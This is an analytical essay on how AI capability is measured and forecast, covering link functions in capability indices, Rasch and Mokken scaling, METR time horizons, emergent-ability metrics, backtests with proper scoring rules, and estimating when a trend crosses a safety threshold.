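The distances in a capability index depend on its link function, the curve that relates ability to pass rate. With a logistic curve and a slope of 1, raising the pass rate from 27 to 50 percent takes one unit of ability, and raising it from 27 to 88 percent takes three. Another curve would give different distances, and the data give little basis for choosing between them, as Ho and colleagues found when they used a clipped straight line.

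Lewis considers this a minor problem for the broad trend. Replacing each AI model's index value with its rank hardly changes the chart, since values and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97. But ranks contain no information about the distances between models, so if they also produce a fairly straight chart, straightness is weak evidence that the index has those distances right.

A more serious problem is that the fit assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and slope. Suppose AI progress is slowing, but each benchmark covers a narrower range of ability than the one before. Scores on the newest benchmark would still rise quickly. The fit can distinguish this from steady progress only by assuming that, on every benchmark, going from 27 to 50 percent takes the same gain in ability as going from 73 to 88 percent. Without that assumption, the scores determine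 only the order of the AI models.

### One picture on three axes

A chart of the index shows a fairly straight line, while a chart of the time horizon in hours curves upwards. Lewis argues that the two charts show nearly the same thing, because the index is roughly linear in the logarithm of the horizon. Epoch AI's trend of 14 index points a year and METR's recent doubling time of 89 days together imply that the index rises about 3.4 points each time the horizon doubles.

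The plain pass rate on METR's task suite gives almost the same picture. Lewis finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points of score, which fits how METR built the suite. Tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours of human time would cover 16.7 doublings, with 6 percent of the tasks in each. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5's 293 minutes, so by this rule their scores should differ by about 8 points.

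For ranking AI models that took the same suite, the horizon adds very little information beyond accuracy. But the 6-point rule depends on the suite's mix of task lengths, and it would change if METR doubled the number of tasks between one and four hours. The horizon corrects for such bunching of task lengths. It can also be used to predict that failures will be concentrated among the long tasks, which a total score can't.

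Whether to count hours or doublings matters much more. If ability were proportional to hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a gain of 426 minutes, more than the 293 minutes gained in the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this implausible for a version update. The same problem would arise with other AI models, because anything that doubles every six months gains more in the latest seven months than in all the time before.

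The choice of unit also changes how much AI progress appears to have sped up. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grew by about 29 minutes, or 2.1 doublings, a year. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, it grew by about 310 minutes, or 3.1 doublings, a year. The pace therefore rose nearly elevenfold when measured in minutes, but only by about half when measured in doublings.

Lewis suggests that the exponential curve comes from people rather than from AI:

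human time ≈ 10^(difficulty − the person's ability)

A child who hasn't memorized the multiplication tables takes much longer to work them out than an adult does. An adult with no training would need weeks with the textbooks to answer a question from a doctoral exam. Psychologists also find that the time people take to answer test questions follows a roughly log-normal distribution, and that a more able person is faster by a constant factor. If each doubling of human time is an equal step in difficulty, then exponential growth in the time horizon is steady growth in ability.

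Lewis does not rule out the other interpretation. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so someone interested in economic value might reasonably treat a doubled horizon as doubled capability.

### What testing theory offers

Statisticians who study human exams have argued about distances for decades. The Rasch version of IRT, with its single discrimination for all items, has the best claim to them. One more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every item by the same factor, about 2.7. There is even a way to check the distances without assuming a link function. It uses trade-offs between test-takers and items, as in these invented pass rates:

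| AI model | Task q | Task r | Task s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 43% | 27% |
| B | 75% | 60% | 43% |
| C | 86% | 75% | 60% |

A passes task q as often as B passes the harder task r, so the step from A to B exactly offsets the change from q to r. The step from B to C offsets the same change, so the two steps are equal. Comparing the steps using tasks r and s must also show that they are equal, and here it does. If C passed task s only 50 percent of the time, that comparison would make the second step smaller than the first, and no additive scale could fit the table.

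This is the theory of additive conjoint measurement. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, uses it to answer a common objection to IRT, that the ability scale can only be ordinal because any stretching of it can be offset by changing the curve. Ballou replies that stretching destroys the information in the trade-offs. An extended version of the theory also allows items to differ in discrimination.

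Ballou thinks real data are highly unlikely to satisfy the conditions exactly, but violations are hard to detect when each person gives only one pass or fail per item. *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement* makes the opposite complaint, that with enough data every test would show violations, because no behaviour depends on exactly one trait. Asking how large the violations are is more useful than asking whether there are any.

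An AI model can attempt the same task a hundred times without remembering it, which should make AI easier to test than people. But as noted earlier, most sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all passes or all failures, so the data contain few trade-offs to compare.

Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, raises the general objection that an IRT fit gets all its information about distances from the random part of performance, whose shape the statistician has assumed. If ability alone decided every answer, passing an item would show only that the test-taker's ability was at least as high as the item's difficulty. The results would rank people and items but give no information about the distances between them.

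Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, argued that Michell's criticisms apply to older test theory and are largely irrelevant to IRT. One possible defence of IRT is that a good fit supports the assumption that ability has real distances. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, answers that the fit proves little when test-makers throw out the items that fit badly. He adds that researchers escape the charge of pathological science if they state that distances are an assumption and accept that it needs testing, which a forecaster can do in a sentence.

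Those who don't want to make the assumption can use the ordinal models that Robert Mokken introduced in 1971. These models require only that success on each item becomes more likely as ability rises, and that the curves plotting the chance of success against ability don't cross for different items. They rank AI models and tasks but don't show how far apart they are.

Lewis describes the choice between a Rasch scale and a Mokken scale as one between two seriously flawed options. A Rasch scale has real distances, but they are distances in the odds of answering test questions correctly, and how those distances relate to ability is unknown. For example, the best chess programs would never lose to a human, yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess. A Mokken scale makes no doubtful assumption about curves, but forecasters can't use it to measure how fast ability is changing.

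In *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, Lord (1974) found that harder items tended to have higher discrimination in all six sets of test data examined, and that a suitable stretching of the ability scale could remove the pattern. Ballou gives the formula for one such stretching, which turns three equal steps (−1 to 0, 0 to 1 and 1 to 2) into steps with relative sizes of 0.97, 1.42 and 2.05. The predicted chance of success on every item stays exactly the same, but progress that was steady on the original scale roughly doubles in pace on the stretched one.

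### The same dispute in schools

Test scales that span school grades are the closest human equivalent of an AI capability index that spans years. On a widely used American test from 1981, average maths scores rose 186 points between first and second grade and not at all between eleventh and twelfth. Some of this slowdown could come from errors in joining the tests for different grades. Another organization doesn't need to join tests because it draws all its questions from one bank, yet its reading gains also shrank, from 14.7 points between second and third grade to 1.9 between eighth and ninth. Either pupils learn less in later grades or the scale understates the differences between those grades.

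Ballou asked 108 education faculty and graduate students to compare two pupils, each of whom can answer two questions out of seven. One pupil's questions are simple arithmetic, and the other's include fractions, algebra and solid geometry. Ballou asked which pupil has to learn more mathematics to get all seven right. On a Rasch scale, both need the same gain in ability, but only 15 people said both had to learn the same amount. Another 47 chose the pupil with the harder questions, 13 chose the other pupil, and 33 said there was no way to tell.

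Even a mild rescaling can overturn a comparison of growth rates. Ballou applied a gentle curve to one state's maths scale so that the median pupil gained about the same amount every year. Between second and third grade, pupils at the 90th percentile grew 0.95 times as much as pupils at the 10th on the original scale, and 7.9 times as much on the new one.

### One bend on two charts

Epoch AI found that its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40 percent faster that October. Lewis argues that the same feature of how the tests were built could have caused both accelerations, so the two measures may not confirm each other as they seem to.

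People write benchmarks to separate current AI models. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, test-makers produced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which those models do well. Suppose reasoning has always improved by two units a year and knowledge by one. Old tests that weight the two equally would show progress of 1.5 units a year, and new tests of reasoning alone would show 2. An index that switched from the old tests to the new ones would rise a third faster, even though neither skill was improving any faster than before.

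More benchmarks wouldn't necessarily help. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* guesses that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might be worth only about three independent data points.

Lewis's evidence comes from the slopes in Epoch AI's fit. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or twice as steep without the penalty that shrinks the slopes. If benchmarks had shifted towards the strengths of newer AI models, those models would pull further ahead on the new tests and produce this pattern. But Lord's remedy for the same pattern stretches the top of the scale until all the slopes are equal. That would make recent gains about 1.5 times as large and turn a 1.9-fold acceleration into a nearly 2.9-fold one. So the slopes alone aren't enough to tell whether the index overstates or understates the acceleration.

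For the time horizon, Lewis points to the boundary between two groups of tasks in METR's suite. The easiest quarter are quick software questions, and most of the rest come from a separate set of longer tasks. A long task separates AI models more sharply if it is a chain of short steps. An AI model that gets 99 percent of steps right will finish a 50-step task 61 percent of the time, and one that gets 97 percent right will finish it 22 percent. Steady progress would then raise scores slowly across the short tasks and faster across the long ones, with a bend near 25 percent, about where Lewis sees one.

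The timing doesn't fit very well, because GPT-4's horizon was already 3.5 minutes in March 2023, beyond the quick questions, and METR's doubling time is shorter for AI models released since 2024 (89 days) than for those released since 2023 (131 days). At least some of the speed-up therefore came after the frontier had passed the join. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, described in the last section, is a more plausible source of distortion in those years.

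Lewis calls the case far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may in fact separate AI models better, and the fit may have allowed for that correctly. Older benchmarks may also seem worse at separating models because most of the AI models in the data are recent and score near the top on them. Lewis had to look up some missing release dates, and didn't refit the index on subsets of the benchmarks.

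An index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks, shows no acceleration. Lewis treats it as a rough control because it is a single test with low discrimination. *WeirdML time horizons* also found that one curve fitted its data well from June 2023 to February 2026. Epoch AI offers another explanation for the lack of acceleration, that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a set-up developers haven't focused on in recent training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a bend would be hard to detect.

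The history of individual developers is more informative, because a distortion at one point on the scale should bend every developer's line as its AI models pass that point. But nostalgebraist found, in the notes cited earlier, that OpenAI's line bent in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, although both companies had AI models at similar levels in between. That counts against such a distortion. It doesn't rule out a scale tilted towards reasoning, because each company's line would then bend when the company began large-scale reasoning training, just as it would if the acceleration were real.

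A bend that appeared on the long tasks alone, or on a fixed mix of older, unsaturated tests, would refute the shared-cause explanation. If the bend vanished on such tests but remained on the newer ones, Lewis would probably be right. Even then, AI models would have become better at reasoning, but it would be a mistake to call that a speed-up in everything.

### A sharp bend that the metric made

A scale can also make steady progress look sudden, as in the best-known case of a misleading metric in AI. Around 2022, researchers reported that large language models seemed to gain some abilities suddenly, scoring near zero until they reached a certain size and then improving quickly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often came from the scoring. On BIG-Bench, more than 92 percent of the reported cases used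 one of two all-or-nothing metrics. One gave credit only if the whole answer matched exactly, and the other only if the correct option received the highest probability.

Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long, and each new AI model halves the error rate per token:

| Error per token | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 68% | 0.04% |
| 16% | 84% | 3% |
| 8% | 92% | 19% |
| 4% | 96% | 44% |
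| 2% | 98% | 67% |

The share of correct tokens rises ever more slowly, while the share of correct answers rises sharply after the second AI model. The logarithm of the token error rate falls by the same amount from each model to the next. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the sudden jumps became smooth improvements. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by deliberately choosing harsh metrics.

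The jump can still be real. Someone who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from an answer with 18 correct digits out of 20, so the third column is the one that matters to them. Forecasters can use a smooth underlying curve to anticipate a jump in the metric people care about, but only if they know how to convert one into the other. Here, that requires knowing the length of the answer and whether the errors are independent.

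### What the calendar and the stopwatch add

Defenders of these scales can reasonably argue that the straight lines aren't built in, because the software estimates abilities without using release dates. Epoch AI fits its trends afterwards, and by interpolating between record scores it checked that more frequent releases weren't creating the acceleration. The abilities could have risen irregularly or shown little relation to time. Their regular rise is therefore an empirical finding, and it gives forecasters a reason to expect the pattern to continue for a while.

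However, the regularity doesn't show that equal distances on the scale represent equal gains in ability, because smoothly stretching the scale would turn the line into an equally regular curve. Dates can also affect the scale indirectly, because test-makers release harder benchmarks as AI models improve. The regular rise therefore partly reflects how benchmarks and models have developed together.

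The time horizon has a stronger defence. METR timed people on the tasks before measuring AI models against those times, as described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of its paper. This protects the horizon from Michell's objection about the shape of errors. If an AI model passed every task up to two hours and failed every longer one, an IRT fit would have no information about distance, but the horizon would still be two hours. Lewis accepts that the link between human time and AI success is a finding rather than a definition, and disputes only what it implies about ability.

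An example from Ballou shows how both sides can be right. A factory has 30 workers and 30 machines and records only the daily output of each pairing. A measurement theorist uses the trade-offs in output to place the workers on an interval scale. An engineer with a stopwatch finds that output is the share of time the worker is working multiplied by the share of time the machine is running, and proposes measuring workers by the first share. The theorist's scale is the logarithm of the engineer's. Each scale is correct about something, so the choice between them depends on what the factory's managers want to know.

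IRT abilities resemble the theorist's scale, and hours resemble the engineer's. A forecaster has some reason to use hours when estimating how much paid work an AI model could take on, but will usually do better with abilities or log hours when predicting how soon it will solve the next set of problems. Neither choice lets the forecaster claim to have measured general capability.

### Testing a claim about the trend

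Most of this can be turned into checks that a forecaster can run.

**Change the link function.** Refit the scale with several curves, including asymmetric ones, and report the size of any bend under each.

One check is to drop parts of the test. You can refit the index with only the older benchmarks, then with only the newer ones, or refit a time horizon without the short tasks. Lewis warns that a bend may vanish from a smaller data set just because the data are noisier. Simulating results with a known acceleration can show whether the reduced test would have detected it.

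*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each AI model instead of one. If the trend bends on only one axis, the general index has mixed a change in that skill with a change in the tests.

One check is to calculate how much the scale would have to be distorted to remove the result. Scores on Epoch AI's index rise 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for models with it. These rates would be equal only if a point gained by reasoning models were worth 43 percent of a point gained by the others, so anyone who doubts the acceleration has to believe in a distortion that large. Removing the 40 percent speed-up in the time horizon would take a much smaller distortion, since a doubling after October 2024 would only need to be worth 71 percent of an earlier one.

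**Replacing the values with ranks** shows which conclusions don't depend on the distances between values, since those conclusions will still hold. Ranks shouldn't become the new vertical axis, though, because a developer could raise its rank by 100 places just by splitting one large improvement into 100 small releases.

Stretching the scale affects comparisons along the time axis least. It moves AI models up or down but doesn't change their release dates, and two models at the same level remain equal.

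| Claim | Does it survive any order-preserving rescaling? |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-5 within about three months | Yes |
| One developer reaches its rival's level eight months later | Yes |
| One developer took less time than another to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's | Yes |
| An AI model now needs a sixth of the compute to reach last year's level | Yes |
| Progress is linear, or exponential | No |
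| The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | No |
| Progress has doubled in speed since 2024 | No |
| A straight line reaches the threshold in 2028 | No, because a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another |

The claims marked "yes" still depend on which benchmarks went into the scale and on having enough data to rank the AI models correctly. A different mix of benchmarks could change the ranking, and we can't detect that by reasoning about rescaling.

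The claims marked "no" can still be useful if the forecaster names the scale. Unlike "AI is improving exponentially," the claim "The time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024" is a clear statement about METR's tasks that later measurements can prove wrong. Lewis advises breaking questions about general capability into specific ones and arguing about each in its own units.

Anthropic's threshold, progress at twice the earlier rate, is one of the claims that don't survive a change of scale. A safer version would use compute, which has physical units. If the compute needed to match a given AI model used to fall sixfold each year, twice that rate would be a 36-fold fall each year. Developers could measure this by finding pairs of AI models with equal ability but different amounts of training compute, without having to say how far apart any two levels of ability are. A precise measurement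 would be difficult, since Ho and colleagues' estimates of the yearly fall varied widely.

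## Comparing forecasts made on raw and transformed scales

A forecaster can fairly compare a raw trend with a transformed one by converting both predictions to pass rates on the same tasks, then checking them against AI models left out of both fits. This works even if nobody knows which scale correctly represents differences in ability, because the outcome doesn't depend on the scale. For example, a forecast that the best AI model will pass 80 percent of a fixed set of tasks next year will be right or wrong regardless of the scale used to make it.

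### Why R² can't pick the winner

Charts of AI progress often come with an R², the share of the variation in the plotted quantity that the line explains. Changing the scale changes that quantity, so R² values from different scales aren't comparable. Suppose a line predicts 60 percent for an AI model that scores 50 percent, and 99.9 percent for one that scores 99 percent. The first error is 11 times as large as the second in percentage points, but the second is nearly six times as large as the first in logits.

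In an invented example, the best scores on a test are 35, 45, 55 and 65 percent in years 1 to 4. A straight line through the scores has an R² of exactly 1, and a straight line through their logits has an R² of 0.9999. Extending both gives these forecasts:

| Year | Line in raw score | Line in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 74% |
| 6 | 85% | 81% |
| 7 | 95% | 86% |
| 8 | 105% | 91% |

The raw line has the better R² but predicts an impossible score in year 8. No sensible forecaster would publish that, so a fair comparison is between the logit line and a raw line capped at the audited ceiling.

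It can take years to find out which line is better. In year 5 the forecasts differ by 1.3 points, while a score on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points. The test would need more than 4,000 tasks for the gap to be twice the standard error. By year 7 the gap is almost nine points, and 100 tasks would usually be enough to tell the forecasts apart, but by then an error of a few points in the ceiling could also determine which line looks better.

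### Scoring the forecasts

A backtest repeats the contest on past data:

1. Choose a cut-off date and fit everything to results from before it, including task difficulties and benchmark slopes as well as the trend. If later scores help to set the difficulties, the transformed line has an unfair advantage.
2. Use each line to predict how later AI models will do on the same audited tasks, with the same tools and prompts.
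3. Score the predictions with a proper scoring rule.
4. Repeat with other cut-off dates.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), is proper. If an AI model's true chance of passing a task is 90 percent, a forecast of 90 percent has an expected penalty of 0.09, and forecasts of 80 or 100 percent both have 0.10. The absolute gap is not proper, because in the same case a forecast of 90 percent has an expected penalty of 0.18 and a forecast of 100 percent has only 0.10.

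The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It suits saturated tests better than the Brier score because it penalizes overconfidence near 100 percent more heavily. If the true pass rate is 99 percent, forecasting 99.9 percent raises the expected Brier penalty by less than 1 percent and the expected logarithmic penalty by 25 percent.

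An error in a trend shifts the predictions for every task an AI model attempts, so a thousand tasks run on two new AI models provide only about two independent tests of the trend. Nguyen and Fithian used proper scores to compare ways of estimating time horizons, but they held out families of tasks. Their comparison shows how well a scale predicts known AI models' performance on new tasks, whereas a forecaster needs to predict how new AI models will perform.

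### Forecasts of agent benchmarks

In the most systematic backtest so far, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods using 38 language models with scores on six benchmarks. They sorted the language models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on.

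Two methods predicted a benchmark score directly, from release date or from training compute. The other four first predicted a general measure of capability, then converted it to a benchmark score. This measure was either the first principal component of the AI models' other benchmark scores or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The table gives the typical error on frontier models, in percentage points.

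| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Using the principal component as an intermediate scale reduced the error whether the forecast started from release date or from compute. Using Elo reduced the error for forecasts from release date but made it much larger for forecasts from compute.

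All six methods ended with a logistic curve, so the experiment didn't compare a logit transformation with a straight line fitted to raw pass rates. It is better evidence for borrowing information from other benchmarks. The experiment was also small, with few frontier AI models in each test period and some periods lasting only two months. Pimpale and colleagues say this leaves little evidence about longer forecasts.

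They then made dated predictions for three agent benchmarks, using release date to predict Elo and Elo to predict the score. Scores depended heavily on set-up, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solving about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified with their simple tools and 62 percent with the best public ones. So they made separate forecasts for simple and well-tuned set-ups, except on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering where a score of 1 is the expert baseline. The first two rows below use the well-tuned forecasts.

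| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Best result around then |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.5, 32 of 39 tasks) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | Above 1 |

The forecast was too high on one test and too low on the other two. The method assumed that a perfect solver could score 100 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's later audit implied a ceiling of about 84 percent, which is below the forecast. The two low forecasts are consistent with the paper's warning that reasoning models, which had just appeared, might speed up progress. The early result on RE-Bench fell within the 95% interval for reaching the expert baseline, but that interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, wide enough to include almost any outcome.

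### Forecasts from a capability index

Ho and colleagues tested their index by extrapolating its frontier trend from September 2024, and the forecast was slightly too low over the following year. They deliberately chose a difficult date, just before the first reasoning models, and every AI model that set a record after it was a reasoning model. The small error is encouraging given that choice, but they didn't compare it with the error from extrapolating raw scores on the same benchmarks.

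Their forecast for October 2028 is a capability of about 4.4 units, from a trend of 0.55 units a year. Most of their data start in 2023. Adding the sparse earlier results lowers the trend to 0.42 units a year and the forecast to about 3.8, and the backtest then misses by more. The difference looks small until it is converted to a time horizon with their formula:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

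A capability of 4.4 gives about 1,900 hours, and 3.8 gives about 210. The paper's main forecast is 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30. By the formula, these are 168-hour weeks, so 17 weeks is more than 2,800 hours, or about 70 ordinary working weeks.

A rough check of the forecasts is already possible. The main trend implies a horizon of about 40 to 55 hours for November 2026, and the trend that includes the older data implies about 11. Faisal reports a horizon of a working week for GPT-6 Astra, which favours the steeper main trend. But this is one comparison, a third of the way into the forecast period, and the reported horizon comes from a different task suite from the one the formula is based on.

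### Four curves through METR's data

In early 2026 Jonas Moss, an analyst outside METR, refitted METR's results with a form of item response theory in which tasks that take humans the same time can differ in difficulty. Moss then modeled the growth of ability over time as a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law and a curve that levels off. The straight line means exponential growth in hours, and the fitted quadratic and power law both grew faster than that.

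All four curves fitted about equally well, each with a Brier score of 0.067 and total logarithmic scores within about six points of one another. The levelling-off curve almost never reached tasks that take a person a month, while the other three eventually did. The unbounded scale removed the limit at 100 percent but did not settle whether ability itself would level off.

METR's Thomas Kwa replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the shapes looked unlikely to fit the older results. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would do best over the whole period. When Moss added the older data, the gap in logarithmic scores shrank to about three points. With any of the four shapes, a single smooth curve fit poorly around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the trend bends. These scores don't confirm Kwa's view of the shapes, though he may still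 be right.

Moss used leave-one-out scores, which estimate how well a fit predicts one result when it has all the others. These scores could hardly have separated the trend shapes. An AI model's other results already show how able it is, and Moss's equation lets each model sit above or below the trend, so the trend's shape makes little difference to the prediction. A test of the shape has to withhold all of the newest AI models' results.

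### What an 80% horizon means

Moss also argued that "80 percent success" can mean either the chance of success on a task of typical difficulty for its length or the average chance over all tasks of that length. If an AI model has a 99 percent chance of success on a third of one-hour tasks, 80 percent on another third and 20 percent on the rest, it succeeds 80 percent of the time on the typical task but only 66 percent overall.

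In Moss's first version, the newest AI model had a typical-task horizon of about 110 minutes and an average horizon of about 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss concluded that METR was reporting something close to the optimistic, typical-task horizon. Kwa pointed out that METR fits its curve to runs on both easy and hard tasks, which brings it closer to the average, and Moss accepted the correction.

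The five-minute figure is doubtful too. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, and its average-task horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's, probably because Moss's fit treats errors in the estimated human times as real variation in difficulty. METR has also found that reasonable alternative curves can raise recent 80% horizons by up to 100%. A forecaster who extends an 80% trend should therefore say which definition the trend uses.

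The choice moves a forecast date less than these gaps suggest, because it shifts the whole line without changing its slope much. In one of Moss's examples, the average date for reaching a very distant threshold moved by about ten months.

### A prediction for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. This was above the slightly under 20 hours implied by the long-run trend, because recent growth looked faster to Cotra. Seven weeks later, after METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

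If GPT-6 Astra's working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the January median was 0.7 doublings too low and the March guess is so far at least 1.3 doublings too high. The year has a few weeks left, and newer AI models may have longer horizons, but the March revision may have been too large a response to one noisy measurement.

The same episode allows a direct comparison of scales. METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 4.9 hours. Here is where different lines from that point would have arrived a year later:

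| Line | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Straight in hours, at the 2025 rate | 10 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days (the trend since 2019) | 18 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days (since 2023) | 34 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days (since 2024) | 84 hours |

The straight line fitted to hours underestimates the outcome by a factor of four, which is good evidence for plotting the logarithm. But the three lines on the logarithmic scale differ from each other by a factor of almost five, depending on how much history they fit, so that choice matters as much as the choice of scale.

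The forecast's miss may partly reflect the change of task suite. Cotra noted in January that METR would need new tasks to measure a horizon of even 24 hours, and the November measurements by Kinniment and colleagues used the new suite, TH2. When METR (2026) changed suites in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, or 0.6 doublings. A similar shift would explain most of the gap between 24 hours and 40, but a straight-line forecast in hours would still miss. To separate progress from the change of tasks, METR would have to compare old and new AI models on the tasks that both suites share.

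One outcome is also weak evidence about whether the forecaster's probabilities were sound, since a result at the 80th percentile should be matched or beaten one time in five. Cotra's December 2024 forecasts for the end of 2025 had erred in the other direction and were too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2 to 24 percent a week after the forecast.

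FrontierMath also shows why converting a forecast back to a pass rate requires auditing the test's problems to determine the highest achievable score. The January 2026 forecast put Epoch AI's index at 169 by December, which corresponded to about 85 percent on the test's first three tiers. Cotra lowered that to 80 percent to allow for saturation. In May, Epoch AI's review found apparent fatal errors in about a third of the problems, which could have put the ceiling near 70 percent.

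### When to trust the transformed line

A line fitted on the transformed scale deserves more trust than one fitted to raw pass rates if it has better predicted later AI models' pass rates on the same tasks from several cut-off dates. These backtests should look as far ahead as the forecast does, since success over two months is weak support for a three-year projection. The forecast should also change little under another plausible link function or ceiling. Without a backtest, the case for the transformed line is strongest when the raw trend is about to reach the ceiling. The raw trend must then flatten, though the transform may still get the shape of the curve wrong.

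The raw scale is usually better for short forecasts in the middle of the range. Between pass rates of about 30 and 70 percent, forecasts on the two scales nearly coincide, and the raw forecast needs no assumption about difficulty and is easier to check. The raw scale also suits decisions that depend on the pass rate itself, as long as the forecast stays well below the ceiling.

Sometimes neither the raw nor the transformed trend is reliable enough to extrapolate. If the best AI model passes almost every task, its score gives only a lower bound on its ability, and if every AI model scores near zero, the slope of the trend is a guess. A new training method can also break a trend that had passed earlier backtests, as reasoning models did in 2024. In these cases, a forecaster does better to publish the bound or a few explicit scenarios, and to look for tasks that can still distinguish AI models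 by ability.

The time-horizon scale may also change meaning when horizons become very long. Cotra notes that a one-hour debugging task is nearly impossible to divide among several people, whereas a month-long software project is fairly easy to split up. If most long projects are really collections of shorter tasks, an AI model that can reliably do 80 hours of work might manage projects of almost any length by dividing them among copies of itself. Its horizon in hours would then rise sharply without a matching jump in ability, and a straight line fitted to shorter tasks would not predict the rise. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by how long a large team would need, which would count only the part of the work that can't be done in parallel.

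## Mapping a transformed trend back to a threshold, with its uncertainty

A safety policy needs a date, or at least a range of dates. To get one from a trend in doublings, logits or index points, a forecaster finds when the line reaches the capability threshold. Doing this once, with the best-fitting line, gives a single date and no idea how wrong it might be. It is better to repeat the calculation thousands of times:

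1. Place the threshold on the scale.
2. Draw a plausible ability for every AI model, given the errors in the measurements.
3. Fit the trend to those abilities.
4. Calculate when that trend reaches the threshold.
5. After many repeats, sort the dates and report the median and an interval, such as the dates by which 10 and 90 percent of the draws have crossed.

### A worked example

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is a useful test because it is so imprecise. As Cotra reported, the 50% time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Take as the threshold a horizon of 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues count as a month of work, and suppose the horizon doubles every four months. The time left is then

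months to crossing = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings, or 15 months, so the crossing comes in May 2027. If the true starting horizon was 66 hours, reaching 167 takes 1.3 doublings, or 5 months. If it was 5.3 hours, reaching 167 takes 5.0 doublings, or 20 months. Uncertainty about the starting level alone therefore spreads the crossing date from July 2026 to October 2027.

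The doubling time is uncertain too. METR's data give 89 days for AI models released since 2024 and 196 days for the whole period since 2019. The faster rate began as a speculative estimate from only six data points, as *METR Time Horizons* (2026) points out, so a forecaster in 2025 could reasonably have ignored it. The table shows the months to crossing for each combination:

| Doubling time | True horizon 66 hours | True horizon 12 hours | True horizon 5.3 hours |
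|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| 4 months | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 196 days | 9 | 24 | 32 |

The extremes, 4 and 32 months, overstate the uncertainty because each requires both inputs to be badly off at once. Random draws of both inputs weight each combination by its probability. Suppose the error in the starting level, measured in doublings, follows a bell curve stretched on the upper side to match METR's interval. Suppose also that the doubling time has a median of 4 months and a 95% interval from 2.5 to 6.4. If the two errors are independent, the median crossing comes after 14 months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 26. Including uncertainty in the doubling time moves the late end by six months but barely moves the early end, because an AI model already at 66 hours needs few more doublings to reach the threshold.

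In practice the two errors aren't independent, because a higher estimate for the newest AI model also makes the fitted line steeper. For example, suppose the line is fitted only to GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 66 hours, the doubling time is 3.5 months and the line crosses the threshold after 5 months. If it was 5.3 hours, the doubling time is 5.4 months and the line crosses after 27 months. A real trend uses many more AI models, which weakens the link, but the forecaster should still sample the abilities first and then fit the slope to them.

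The median looks accurate so far. Faisal reports a time horizon of one working week for GPT-6 Astra in November 2026. If that horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in about seven months, around the middle of 2027.

Earlier forecasts did worse. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their 2025 trend and put the same threshold between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. The newer doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is below that interval, which accounted for sampling error in the old rate but not for a change in the rate.

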